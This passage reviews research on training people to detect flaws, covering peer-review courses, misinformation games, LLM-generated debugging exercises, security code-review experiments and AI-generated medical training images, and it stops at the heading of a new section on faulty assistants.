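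The trainees were more positive. Those with mentors rated the improvement in their understanding of research methods at 3.69 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for those without. In the BMJ trial, 81% of the workshop participants who were asked expected to write better reviews, as did 82% of the reviewers who received the package and completed the second review. Trainees' satisfaction with a course is evidently a poor guide to how much it improved their checking.

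Longer training on real submissions may do better. Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the researcher-led "Peerspectives" peer review training course on review quality*, followed 80 doctoral students through a course of about 18 weeks. The students had 12 hours of lectures, then spent 12 hours in small groups with an experienced mentor, reviewing manuscripts that the BMJ was considering. Two of the journal's editors, who did not know which reviews were written before the course and which after, rated the later ones an average of 0.36 points higher on a five-point scale.

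These manuscripts contained natural flaws, so the students practised on realistic material, but there was no answer key. They learned from what the mentor and the other students noticed. The course had no control group, and the students might have improved over those months anyway. The results also measure the overall quality of a review, which depends on tone and constructive advice as well as on finding errors. The study does not show whether planted flaws would have worked better or worse.

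Other trials have tested whether training improves reviews of real submissions. Bruce and colleagues found five training comparisons, four of which used manuscripts submitted to a journal. Three of these tested written feedback from editors, and one tested pairing new reviewers with experienced ones. In their analysis, training did not improve the quality of reviews, but adding a statistician to the reviewers improved the final manuscripts by 0.58 standard deviations. A journal that wants fewer statistical errors soon would probably do better to add a statistician than to run a short course, although this would not make the other reviewers more skilled.

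### Practice at telling true news from false

Experiments on fake news come closer to exercises with planted flaws, because people judge many short items and researchers can include true ones. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023), in *Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment*, had people judge 42 headlines, half of them true, and told them after each one whether they were right. The false headlines came from fact-checking websites and were not invented for the experiment. The exercise mixed true and false examples and gave immediate feedback, following advice from research on category learning.

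One group did the exercise in a plain format and another did it with badges and a progress bar. A third group played *Bad News*, an online game about misinformation, and a fourth had no training. All 282 participants then rated 36 new headlines in the same session. The statistical analysis gave very strong evidence that the groups did not differ in how well they told true headlines from false ones.

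Practice with immediate feedback is therefore not enough by itself. One possible reason is that the practice headlines showed each story's source and the test headlines did not, so trainees who had learned to rely on the source would have lost their main clue. Trainees may also learn little from headlines because a false one can look just like a true one to a reader who does not know the facts. By contrast, a reviewer who understands how Python lists work can find the error in the faulty `make_board` function by reading the code. Practice probably helps more when the flaw is visible in the work.

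The game *Bad News* instead has players produce the misinformation themselves. Over about 15 minutes, they build an online following by spreading false stories with six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. The designers hoped that people who had used these techniques would recognise them later. A related game, *Go Viral!*, takes about five minutes and covers false claims about COVID-19. In most of the early studies, players trusted false news items less after the game than before it, and the researchers concluded that the games worked. But one of these studies left the true items out of its main analysis, and another did not report them at all.

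Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, went back to the data from five studies to find out whether players had become more discerning or just more suspicious. For each person they calculated the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. They also calculated an index of bias that runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for people who are readier to call any item false. Some of the results, before and after the game, were:

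| Group | Area under the ROC curve | Bias towards "false" |
|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 13,564 players, no control group | 0.88 → 0.91 | −0.09 → 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, 96 players | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| The 102 controls in the same study | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| *Go Viral!*, 151 players | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.05 → 0.21 |
| The 235 controls in the same study | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.08 → 0.11 |

In both studies with a control group, players became much more suspicious than the controls, but their discrimination improved about as much as the controls' did. The same happens in Course A of the worked example, where the reviewer catches more flaws only by flagging more of everything.

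The largest study did find a small improvement in discrimination, but its choice of headlines could also explain this. The researchers wrote the false headlines themselves but took the true ones from widely covered news stories. Many players would have known these stories were true and kept trusting them even if the game had made them more suspicious in general. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues found support for this explanation when they plotted the ratings from four of the studies. After the game, people gave lower credibility ratings to items they had been unsure about, whether true or false, but not to items they had been confident about. General suspicion can therefore look like better discrimination if the true items are well known and the false ones are new. A course with planted flaws would run the same risk if its sound items were well-known examples.

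Later experiments have mostly supported this account of *Bad News*. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four replications by student teams, with 353 participants and more true items than the study they repeated. Among players, belief in false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true posts by 0.51, and the ability to tell true posts from false ones did not change.

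In one study of 1,002 people in India, discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations. However, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and a second set afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, ran a similar experiment with 150 people of Indian nationality and swapped the two sets for about half of them. They found no significant change in discrimination or bias. However, each set contained only two true headlines, so the experiment could measure only coarsely how often people reject true headlines.

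Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and, contrary to the sceptical reanalyses, found that both games and short videos consistently improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. Their analysis is by far the larger, and the earlier argument about *Bad News* does not cover its results for videos. But a large sample doesn't correct the faults in any experiment that used true items people already recognised or a second test easier than the first. Both sides also have a stake in the answer, since a co-author of the new analysis helped to develop *Bad News* and the sceptical reanalyses come largely from one research group. The case for the games on their own remains doubtful, and any gain in discrimination is probably small.

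Feedback may help somewhat. Seabrooke and colleagues list an experiment with 2,558 people in which some played *Bad News* and then did exercises with feedback, while others only played the game. Discrimination rose by 0.06 standard deviations with the exercises and did not change significantly without them. People also shifted less towards suspicion with the exercises, by 0.16 standard deviations compared with 0.35 without them. The improvement in discrimination is too small to matter much in practice, but the comparison suggests that people need to learn when their suspicion was wrong as well as when it was right.

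### Flaws written by language models

No published trial seems to have trained readers on flaws written by a language model and then tested them on natural flaws in text. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), a related study, examined how a warning affects people's judgement of text containing facts that a model had invented, but a warning gives people no practice at finding the errors.

The BMJ results give an idea of how large such a trial would have to be. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, reports that the number of errors reviewers found in the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9. With that much variation, a trial would need about 250 people per group at the final test to have a 90% chance of detecting a gain of 0.55 errors. With the BMJ's dropout rate, it would have to recruit about 365 per group. Adjusting for each person's score on an initial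 test would lower these numbers somewhat.

The trial would cost less with short passages than with whole papers, because a reader could judge dozens of passages in the time it takes to review one manuscript. A language model could write the flawed practice passages, and half of the readers could practise on them while the other half spent the same time on text without flaws. Most of the money would then go to experts, who would label ordinary model output for the final test.

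## Training trials with bugs planted in code

In studies, well over a thousand students have done programming exercises with bugs written by language models. But most of these studies examine the exercises themselves and provide much less evidence on whether students find more errors after doing them.

### How the exercises work

*BugSpotter* (Pădurean, Denny and Singla, 2024) describes a tool that produces debugging exercises for beginners. A language model receives a programming problem, reasons about the mistakes students might make, and writes ten faulty solutions, each with a corrected version and an explanation. The tool then runs both versions on a set of tests. It keeps an exercise only if both versions compile and finish in time, the corrected one passes every test, and the faulty one fails at least one. About half of the exercises that GPT-4o wrote passed these checks.

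One problem asks for a function that adds up the positive numbers in a list. The faulty version, in the language C, decides which numbers to add with this line:

```
if (values[i] < 0)
```

The comparison sign points the wrong way, so the function adds up the negative numbers instead of the positive ones. To solve the exercise, a student has to propose a list that exposes the bug and predict what the faulty function and a correct one would each return. For the list 1, −2, 3, the faulty function returns −2 and a correct one returns 4. The tool checks the student's answers immediately by running the code. Predicting the faulty result requires following what the code does, so a student who merely suspects that something is wrong can't pass.

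Ma, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *How to Teach Programming in the AI Era?*, built a more elaborate system, HypoCompass. The student acts as a teaching assistant, and a language model simulates a series of novices who need help with their buggy programs. The student first writes tests that should catch likely mistakes. For each program, the student then picks a test that reveals the bug and chooses an explanation from a list. If the explanation is right, the simulated novice makes the smallest edit that fixes the bug, and the screen highlights the change. If it is wrong, the novice replies with a case where the program's behavior contradicts the explanation.

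HypoCompass chooses its material by comparing which tests each buggy program passes and fails. It selects practice programs that fail very different tests, so that students see varied bugs. The wrong explanations on the list are plausible because they come from other programs that fail nearly the same tests as the program on the screen.

Running a program can confirm that it contains a bug, but not that the model has explained the bug correctly, so Ma and colleagues had people check the material. These reviewers judged 92% of the explanations and 86% of the fixes acceptable. Checking and editing a complete set took about 15 minutes, whereas an experienced teaching assistant needed about an hour to write one. People can still write the bugs themselves, as contractors did when OpenAI trained CriticGPT, an AI critic of code.

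### What the students gained

Ma and colleagues tested HypoCompass on 19 university students with limited programming experience. In a session of about an hour, each student took a test, worked through six buggy programs and took a second test on a different problem. Scores rose by 11.7% (p = 0.033), and the students finished 13.6% faster (p = 0.003). Scores for explaining why a program failed rose most, by 15.8%. Scores for choosing tests that would catch possible errors rose by only 6.1%, but students did this 23.6% faster.

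People wrote the bugs in both tests, and these differed from the bugs the students practised on, so the students could not have succeeded by remembering particular bugs or by learning the habits of one language model. This is modest evidence that the skill transfers to bugs from a new source. Ma and colleagues suggest that it would also carry over to real-world bugs, but the test bugs were planted too.

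The bigger problem is the lack of a control group. All 19 students used HypoCompass, although *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the gain as an improvement over controls. Some students may have done better on the second test because they had just taken a similar one. In the BMJ trial of peer reviewers, even the untrained group found more errors as the trial went on. The estimate of the gain is also imprecise, since the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 22%. Nobody tested the students again later.

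The BugSpotter trial was much larger, but it measured the difficulty of the exercises rather than their effect. Pădurean and colleagues gave 741 students in an introductory C course one exercise on each of three problems. Students were randomly assigned bugs written by either a language model or an instructor. They solved 67% of the model-written exercises on the easiest problem and about 40% on the other two. The instructor-written bugs were slightly easier overall, but success rates did not differ significantly between the two types on any of the problems.

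Language models seem able to supply exercises of about the right difficulty, at least when researchers select the best ones beforehand, as they did here. But equally difficult exercises may not teach equally well. Pădurean and colleagues suggest that the instructor's bugs may have been easier because they were closer to students' own mistakes. If so, those bugs might also be better preparation.

Neither system gives students much practice at deciding whether a program has anything wrong with it. An overseer has to decide that first, as a code reviewer does, whereas someone debugging a program already knows that it fails and has to find out why. Every program in these exercises contains a bug, so students never learn the consequences of rejecting a correct one, and researchers cannot calculate a false-alarm rate. BugSpotter could easily include correct programs and accept "no input will expose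 a bug" as an answer.

### Bugs planted in an assistant's answers

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), by Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, comes closer to the work of checking AI output. It reports on 917 students in a C course at the University of Auckland. The students described in words what a program should do, and GPT-4o-mini wrote it. The system then ran the program on hidden tests before students saw it. If the program failed, they received it unchanged, with its natural bug. If it passed, the same model planted a bug in it, and the system confirmed that the altered program still compiled but no longer passed the tests. The students knew that the assistant was likely to make mistakes, but the screen did not show which bugs were planted.

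The planted bugs were mostly small. One made a program count each negative number twice, and another started a loop one place beyond the end of a list. When the first bug a student met on a task was planted, the student's next attempt resolved it 90% of the time, compared with 51% for natural bugs. Students who edited the code changed a median of 4 characters to repair a planted bug and 24 for a natural one.

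Pădurean and colleagues warn against reading this as a fair comparison of difficulty. The system planted bugs only in correct programs, whereas many natural bugs arose because a student had described the task badly. The two kinds of bug therefore exercised different skills. Students more often repaired planted bugs by hand, and more often responded to natural bugs by clarifying their instructions. Someone who practised only on near-correct programs would be poorly prepared for a well-written program that solves the wrong problem, which is a mistake an AI assistant can easily make.

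The students also had little reason to judge whether a program was correct, because test results showed when it failed and about 93% of the programs they received contained a bug. Assuming that every program was faulty would have worked well here, but it would waste a lot of time with an assistant that is usually right.

About half of the students agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix, and many said the exercise had helped them understand and debug code. One compared it to practising chess puzzles. The study had no control group and did not test what the students had learned, so these opinions are the only evidence of a benefit. The researchers propose a trial in which only some students are given code with planted bugs and all of them then work on new tasks. Such a trial would also help to show whether practising on one-character bugs is worthwhile. In self-play experiments by Wei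 and colleagues, a model learned less from trivial one-line bugs than from larger ones.

### Attention and skill in security reviews

Reviewers can find far more flaws when they are simply reminded what to look for, even if they learn nothing, so a course has to do more than remind them. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on security flaws, which leave a program open to attack even if it otherwise works.

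In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review a 160-line change to a program that registers users of a website. The researchers had planted two flaws. When a database error occurred, the program copied the user's password into a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. The researchers gave one group no special instructions and told the other three to look for security problems. They also gave two of those three groups a checklist.

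| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist fitted to this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The instruction came with a definition of a security flaw but no method for finding one, yet detection rose by about 40 percentage points. Several reviewers who didn't receive the instruction said they had focused on other things, such as the structure of the code. A similar instruction also affects people who write code. In an experiment that Braz and colleagues recount, 12 of the 20 students told to store passwords securely did so at least to some extent, while none of the students who weren't told did.

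The checklists brought no significant further gain, even though every item on the shorter one applied to the code. Still, 32 of the 76 reviewers who had a checklist found it helpful. Braz and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which students with a checklist found more faults and raised half as many false alarms, but also several in which checklists made no difference.

*Less is More* does not report how often reviewers objected to sound code, so the instruction may have directed their search to the right places, made them more willing to object, or both. Most of the instructed reviewers who still missed the use of MD5 said they didn't know enough to recognise the problem. Training could give reviewers that knowledge, which the instruction could not.

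*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment that gives a better idea of how large that gap is. The researchers gave 146 people, again mostly developers, about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. Eighty of them received code that allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input field. The other 66 received code that accepted a negative number that would benefit the user. After the first review, the researchers announced that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

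In the first review, 65% found the SQL injection flaw but only 21% found the unchecked number. After the warning, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, bringing the total to 81%. Only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number found it, for a total of 32%. The remaining 60 people never found the flaw, although they knew there was one. The gains after the warning may overstate its effect, because no group took a second look without a warning.

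Both flaws occur because the program accepts whatever a user enters without checking it. Developers recognised SQL injection, the textbook case, much more often than the less familiar flaw of unchecked numbers. A course that drilled them on SQL injection might therefore do little to help them detect unchecked numbers. A course that planted many different flaws with this same cause would probably help more.

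These experiments also set a standard for training trials. A course that raised detection of the unchecked number from 21% to 32% would have done no better than a one-sentence warning. A fair trial would tell both the trained and untrained groups to look for security problems, so that any remaining difference came from the training. It would also need to include sound code.

Existing work on security training does not make this comparison. According to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, considers secure code review probably the most effective way to find security bugs early. *CyberSecurity Challenges* (2021) presents a game, used in industry since 2017, that gives developers practice with secure coding. The paper reports that the game raises awareness and that players enjoy it, but neither result shows that they catch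 more flaws in a colleague's code.

*On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (2022) proposes an experiment that begins with 90 minutes of training in finding vulnerabilities. The aim is to test whether reviewers do better with a relevant extract than with a whole file, so all participants receive the training, and the experiment cannot measure its effect. According to the plan, several earlier studies did not mention training their participants, which makes it hard to compare detection rates across studies.

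### Experienced reviewers and long changes

Almost all the evidence on practice with planted bugs comes from beginners working on single-function programs. The two security experiments tested experienced developers on somewhat longer code but did not train them. How much an experienced reviewer would gain from such practice is unknown.

The gain could be smaller, because professionals already know the common bugs and may miss them mainly through inattention. Training could still be worthwhile if the exercises concentrated on unfamiliar flaws, which most developers in the 2021 experiment missed even after the warning. In that experiment, people who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the flaw in the first review, but years of professional work made no significant difference. This fits the idea that practice at reviewing helps. However, people who review often may differ in other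 ways, and *Less is More* found no such link between reviewing often and finding flaws.

Long changes pose difficulties that short exercises don't. A line that looks harmless in its own file can be wrong because of an assumption made in another, so the reviewer has to know which other code to read. The reviewer must also decide where to spend limited time. In *Less is More*, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the logged password, even though the change was only 160 lines. In a change of several thousand lines, a reviewer who could recognise every planted bug in a course might never reach the faulty line.

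Planting realistic bugs in long changes is also harder, because the generator has to account for how parts of the program depend on one another and the tests have to cover those dependencies. The BugSpotter paper lists exercises with several functions as future work, but even those would be much smaller than many changes that professional reviewers judge.

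## Training trials with generated medical images

Trials in medicine often train people on computer-generated images and then test them on images of real patients. Most trials with text and code don't test trainees on flaws that nobody planted. In several of the medical trials, trainees improved on images of real patients after an hour of practice or less. This is encouraging for transfer from generated to real cases, although finding disease in a scan differs in some ways from finding a mistake in someone's work.

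### How the images are made

Some generators produce the whole image. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two models against each other, one to produce images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Generative adversarial networks synthetic optical coherence tomography images as an education tool*, used a GAN to produce OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section. The real scans came from a public collection of about 108,000. The model began with images of 4 × 4 pixels and doubled the resolution in stages to 256 × 256.

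Diffusion models, the other common kind, learn to turn random noise into an image step by step. For *Using artificial intelligence to improve human performance* (2024), Tabuchi, Engelmann and colleagues further trained Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator, on 6,285 real photographs of retinas that were either healthy or had one of five diseases.

Other tools add disease to real scans. *Towards AI-augmented radiology education* (Borgbjerg, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) describes Perception Trainer, a website that inserts simulated lung nodules (small round growths) into chest X-rays. An AI model first outlines the lungs so that every nodule is placed inside them. The program then creates a rounded shape, roughens its surface, blurs it, matches its noise to the surrounding lung and blends it into the X-ray. Three radiologists rated how realistic a mix of real and simulated nodules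 looked, and none could tell the two apart significantly better than chance.

Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, altered patients' X-rays with a generator to show how the same lungs would look if the patient were healthy or had a different illness.

### Disease compared with mistakes

An inserted nodule closely resembles a planted flaw, because its location is known and the untouched X-ray serves as the version without the flaw. The label of a wholly generated image is less certain, because it records only which disease the model was supposed to draw. For this reason, Peng and colleagues had three retina specialists check their images.

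Diseases are probably easier to learn from examples than mistakes are, because two cases of the same retinal disease tend to look alike, while two faulty arguments may have nothing visible in common. The designers of these courses also rarely choose images because they are likely to fool the trainee. The second model in a GAN is trained only to tell real images from generated ones, so training makes the images more realistic without making the disease harder to find. The adaptive generators that Yang and colleagues studied, by contrast, are rewarded when a checker misses the flaw.

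In *Learning ophthalmic anatomy with AI-generated visual resource*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Pro draw eyes with one anatomical error each, such as a lens without the fibres that hold it in place, or blood vessels in the central spot of the retina, which should have none. Two experts reviewed 18 candidate images, including correct ones, and chose six to make three pairs, each with one correct and one faulty drawing. Students spent ten minutes looking for the errors, and the instructor then pointed out and explained each one. Other classes spent the time labelling diagrams.

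The exercise brought no clear gain in knowledge among the 121 students. After adjustment for earlier scores, medical students averaged 73 out of 100 with either exercise. Students from other fields averaged 69 after looking for errors and 60 after labelling diagrams, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.108). The researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual students to each exercise, and three faulty drawings offer very little practice. The test also covered knowledge of anatomy, so it could not show whether students had become better at spotting a wrong drawing.

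Researchers have also planted errors in written radiology reports, but to train language models rather than people. The remaining trials test whether generated examples of disease prepare people for real patients.

### Courses built from generated images

The largest gains came from the course by Tabuchi, Engelmann and colleagues. They taught 161 trainee orthoptists, who assess disorders of the eyes and vision, with 600 generated images of the retina. The course took 53 minutes on average. The students took one test before it and another after it, each with 120 photographs of real patients, 20 from each of the six categories.

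On ultra-widefield photographs, the type the course had imitated, accuracy rose from 43.6% to 74.1%. On standard-field photographs, which the course had never shown, it rose from 42.7% to 68.7%, a gain about 85% as large. A published AI model scored 73.3% on ultra-widefield photographs but only 40% on standard-field ones.

Greater suspicion cannot explain these results, because students had to identify the disease. Someone who called every eye diseased and guessed the disease would score about 17%, no better than guessing among all six answers.

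However, there was no control group. The students took the same tests twice, so they may have recognised some photographs or become used to the format. These effects seem unlikely to explain the whole gain of 30 percentage points, but they could explain part of it. It is also unknown whether the generated images taught the students more than an hour with real photographs or a good textbook would have.

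To address this second question, Peng and colleagues randomly assigned 20 medical students and 20 trainee eye doctors to a 30-minute smartphone course with either generated or real OCT scans. Each course used 48 scans, 12 for each of three conditions and 12 of healthy eyes. Participants answered 50 questions before the course, 50 more five minutes after it, and a third set a week later.

The median score in the group with generated scans rose from 80 to 92 out of 100 just after the course, and the group averaged 92.3 a week later. The group with real scans averaged 66 before the course, 92.9 just after it and 93.2 a week later. The starting scores were probably closer than they look, because the first is a median and the second a mean. Neither the scores nor the improvements differed significantly between the groups.

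Peng and colleagues chose the size of the trial to detect an improvement after training, not to prove that the two kinds of scan teach equally well. The averages and standard deviations at one week imply a 95% confidence interval from 4.6 points worse with generated scans to 2.8 points better, so a large disadvantage seems unlikely, at least on this test. But both groups finished near the maximum score, and harder questions might have revealed a difference. Every group also took a course, so practice at taking the test may have contributed to both groups' gains.

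#### When one disease is rare

Generated images worked less well when students had to recognise a rare cancer. In *Comparative educational effectiveness of AI generated images and traditional lectures*, Tabuchi, Nakajima and colleagues (2024) taught 55 students to distinguish a chalazion, a harmless lump in the eyelid, from sebaceous carcinoma, a rare cancer that looks similar. They randomly assigned the students to practise with generated images or watch a video lecture. Every student took a quiz with 25 images of each condition before and after the training.

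Both groups improved overall, and their accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.124). But they improved on different images:

| Training | Chalazion images with improved accuracy | Carcinoma images with improved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 25 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Video lecture | 19 of 25 | 24 of 25 |

The pattern in the first row could come from a change in the students' response criterion. Students who become more willing to answer "chalazion" will do better on every chalazion and worse on the cancers. A shift in this direction is more dangerous than the reverse because it leaves more cancers undetected. The counts don't show how much accuracy changed on each image, so the students may also have learned something.

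Tabuchi, Nakajima and colleagues conclude that how well such training works depends on the number and quality of the patient images the generator learned from. This is a serious limitation, because teachers most need generated examples of diseases they rarely see, which have the fewest real images for the generator to learn from. The researchers suggest combining generated images with lectures.

#### Pairs that differ in one respect

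Generators can also produce the close contrasts that category-learning researchers recommend. *Deep learning generates synthetic cancer histology for explainability and education* describes a one-hour session in which six trainee pathologists studied two types of thyroid tumour. The generator made each pair of images from the same random starting point, so the two differed mainly in tumour type. The trainees also watched videos in which one type gradually turned into the other.

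The trainees' accuracy on images of real tumours rose from 72.7% to 79.0% (p = 0.021). The second test used different cases from the first, so the trainees could not have improved by remembering the images. The result is promising but preliminary, because the trial had only six trainees and no control group.

Mohr and colleagues' altered X-rays offer a similar contrast within one patient. The researchers asked 42 medical students and doctors to pick out the altered image that showed a given condition, and average accuracy was 67%. The participants did not take another diagnostic test afterwards, so the experiment does not show whether such comparisons improve diagnosis.

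### Inserting lesions into healthy scans

*Simulation training in mammography with AI-generated images*, by Rangarajan, Manivannan and colleagues, tested a tool that let radiology residents insert tumours into mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening. Residents could choose where a tumour went and vary features such as its size and density. The researchers randomly assigned 27 of the 50 residents to practise with the tool and the other 23 to do no practice.

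The residents who practised raised their hit rate, which doctors call sensitivity, by 7.43% (p = 0.03) and their overall accuracy by 6.49% (p = 0.01). Accuracy is a weighted average of the share of cancers found and the share of healthy mammograms correctly passed. If both figures are percentage points from the same test, the residents must also have raised fewer false alarms, unless cancers made up more than 87% of the test. They therefore probably became better at telling healthy from cancerous mammograms, as the reviewer did after Course B in the worked example.

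This result is better than most studies found for *Bad News*, whose players also produce the deceptive material. The reason may be that a resident who inserts a tumour can see exactly how it changes the image. But residents in the control group did no practice, so the trial cannot show whether inserting cancers teaches more than spending the same time on an ordinary set of mammograms.

Perception Trainer works more like a conventional exercise. The trainee clicks on each suspected nodule, and the program marks correct clicks in green and wrong ones in red. Trainees can then highlight the nodules they missed and switch off all the inserted nodules to see the same lungs without them. The program can also be set to insert no nodules, which provides sound items as long as the original X-ray has no unnoticed nodule.

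Borgbjerg and colleagues did not test whether their tool improves detection. They cite an earlier experiment by Auffermann and colleagues in which practice with manually inserted nodules helped trainees from health professions other than radiology.

Teachers can also insert the same lesion into different surrounding tissue. Pesapane, D'Amelio and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Synthetic Data and Generative AI in Breast Imaging*, suggest showing the same subtle tumour in a fatty breast and in a dense one, where the tissue can hide it. This should help trainees learn which features of a tumour remain visible when its background changes.

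Experiments with real X-rays suggest that the background matters a great deal. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020) trained 60 people without medical experience over four days. In each exercise, participants chose which of two X-rays contained a tumour, learned the answer, and then tried to locate the tumour. They began at chance but improved, including on X-rays they had never seen. The tests showed one image at a time, so the skill they gained from pairs carried over to single images.

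When Sha and colleagues showed participants only the tumour or only the background, they did little better on new images than before training. Participants did much better with a larger cut-out that included the tumour and some surrounding tissue. They had apparently learned how a tumour stands out from the lung around it. A simulated nodule that looks right by itself but fits poorly into the lung could therefore teach the wrong contrast.

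Sha and colleagues also found that participants learned about as much from 30 pairs of images, each shown six times per session, as from 60 pairs shown three times. An unlimited supply of generated images may therefore help less than it seems. But they cite an earlier study of pelvic fractures in which a larger set of images improved transfer, so the best number of images probably depends on how much the abnormality varies.

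### How long the skill lasts

Skill at seeing abnormalities can fade within a week. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) gave 15 people without medical training nine practice sessions with real mammograms. Some of the mammograms showed no visible tumour but came from women who had cancer in the other breast or who developed it years later. Earlier experiments had found that radiologists can often sense something is wrong with such images.

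After each answer, participants learned only the mammogram's category, and nobody pointed out any features. The researchers then tested them on 200 mammograms, showing each for half a second. Twelve of the 15 had a higher d′ than before training for every type of mammogram. The nine of them who had also improved steadily during the sessions learned to detect abnormality even in mammograms without a visible tumour. A week later, however, they had retained little of the improvement.

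Peng and colleagues' participants, by contrast, scored as well after a week as they had after five minutes. The difference may be due to the training. Peng and colleagues taught visible signs of disease, which trainees could remember and look for, and used coloured overlays to highlight the important regions, while Raat and colleagues taught people to form an impression at a glance. This explanation is tentative because the two studies also differed in their participants and tests.

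The forensic medicine study *Use of Expert-Validated AI-Generated Forensic Images in Case-Based Learning and Clinical Reasoning* followed medical students for longer. Their clinical reasoning scores were still above the starting level after five to six weeks, whether they had studied generated or conventional images. But teachers had also guided them through cases and discussed the answers, so the lasting improvement can't be attributed to the images alone.

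Occasional refreshers are probably sensible, especially for skills that depend on quick impressions. Raat and colleagues point to evidence that radiologists' skill at such judgements depends on how many cases they read each year, not on years of experience. Regular practice would matter even more for overseers who rarely see a real flaw at work.

### Where the images mislead

A generated image can look realistic and still misrepresent how hard a disease is to see. Myong, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography*, asked five radiologists to classify 103 real chest X-rays and 103 that a GAN had produced. Their accuracy was:

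| Finding | Real X-rays | Generated X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 48.3% | 83.5% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 61.3% | 80.8% |
| Lung mass | 38.5% | 25.3% |
| No disease | 88.7% | 81.9% |

The radiologists recognised the two large abnormalities far more easily in the generated images. They did slightly worse on small lung masses, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.056). Myong and colleagues suggest that a GAN exaggerates large, distinctive features because these help its images pass as real. Trainees who practised on such images would see unusually obvious cases of some diseases. This may help beginners but would poorly prepare anyone for the subtle cases that experts miss.

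Other generators may have the opposite problem. Mohr and colleagues' participants were less accurate on altered X-rays than on real ones. A trainer therefore needs to check the difficulty of each type of image separately, because an average could hide both problems.

Generators also tend to produce mostly common cases. The model in *Assessing realism of artificial intelligence-generated colorectal polyp images*, which generates images of bowel growths, cannot reliably produce rare types. The researchers also had to remove images that contained no growth. A related editorial, *And Artificial Intelligence Created the Polyps…*, calls for a trial that would compare generated images with a conventional atlas and use laboratory diagnoses as the correct answers.

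General-purpose models have produced much worse teaching material than specialised ones. Reith, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2026), in *Widely available, general-purpose generative AI applications for radiology education*, asked GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 220 scans related to emergencies in children's brains, necks and spines. Eight radiologists reviewed the scans, and only 19 (8.6%) were considered suitable for teaching by more than half of them. Some scans had rib-like bones around the brain, and in one the two halves of the brain looked like kidneys. GPT-5 did well on a few subjects, such as skull fractures and bleeding around the brain. A beginner could not have recognised many of the errors. The images date from August to November 2025, so newer models may do better.

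#### Whether trainees can spot the generator's work

In a 2026 study by Cronshaw and Williams, 182 radiologists correctly identified 75.0% of the generated images and 83.4% of the real ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.6. Years of experience made no significant difference. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* summarises the study.

Tordjman and colleagues (2026) found similar accuracy among 17 radiologists from six countries. After learning that some X-rays were fake, the radiologists correctly classified 75% as real or fake in a set that included GPT-4o images and 70% in a set that included images from RoentGen, a specialised model. Before they knew, only 41% had noticed anything odd, according to JUCM. Their diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and fake images. Tordjman told Healthcare in Europe that generated bones are often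 too smooth, spines too straight and fractures too clean.

These signs can spoil a course if only the diseased images have them. In the courses by Peng and colleagues and by Tabuchi, Engelmann and colleagues, the generator produced both the healthy and the diseased examples, so recognising its style would not reveal which eyes were diseased. But if a course mixes real healthy scans with generated diseased ones, trainees could use the style to tell them apart. The same could happen if editing software has altered only the scans with inserted lesions.

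Generating an image from a real scan makes the signs that it is fake less obvious but does not remove them. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* reports that radiologists recognised fakes less often when image generators had modified a normal X-ray than when they had worked from a written description alone. But when the radiologists saw the modified images beside a real one, they identified most of the fakes they had previously missed. This is a problem for teaching with pairs, because the comparison that helps a trainee see the disease can also expose the editing.

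One remedy would be to edit the healthy images too. Pesapane and colleagues describe a model that can insert tumours into sections of mammograms or erase them. A course could mix mammograms in which the model had erased a tumour with others in which it had inserted one. Both kinds would contain traces of editing, so trainees would have to look for the tumour itself.

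## Experiments that let people experience a faulty assistant

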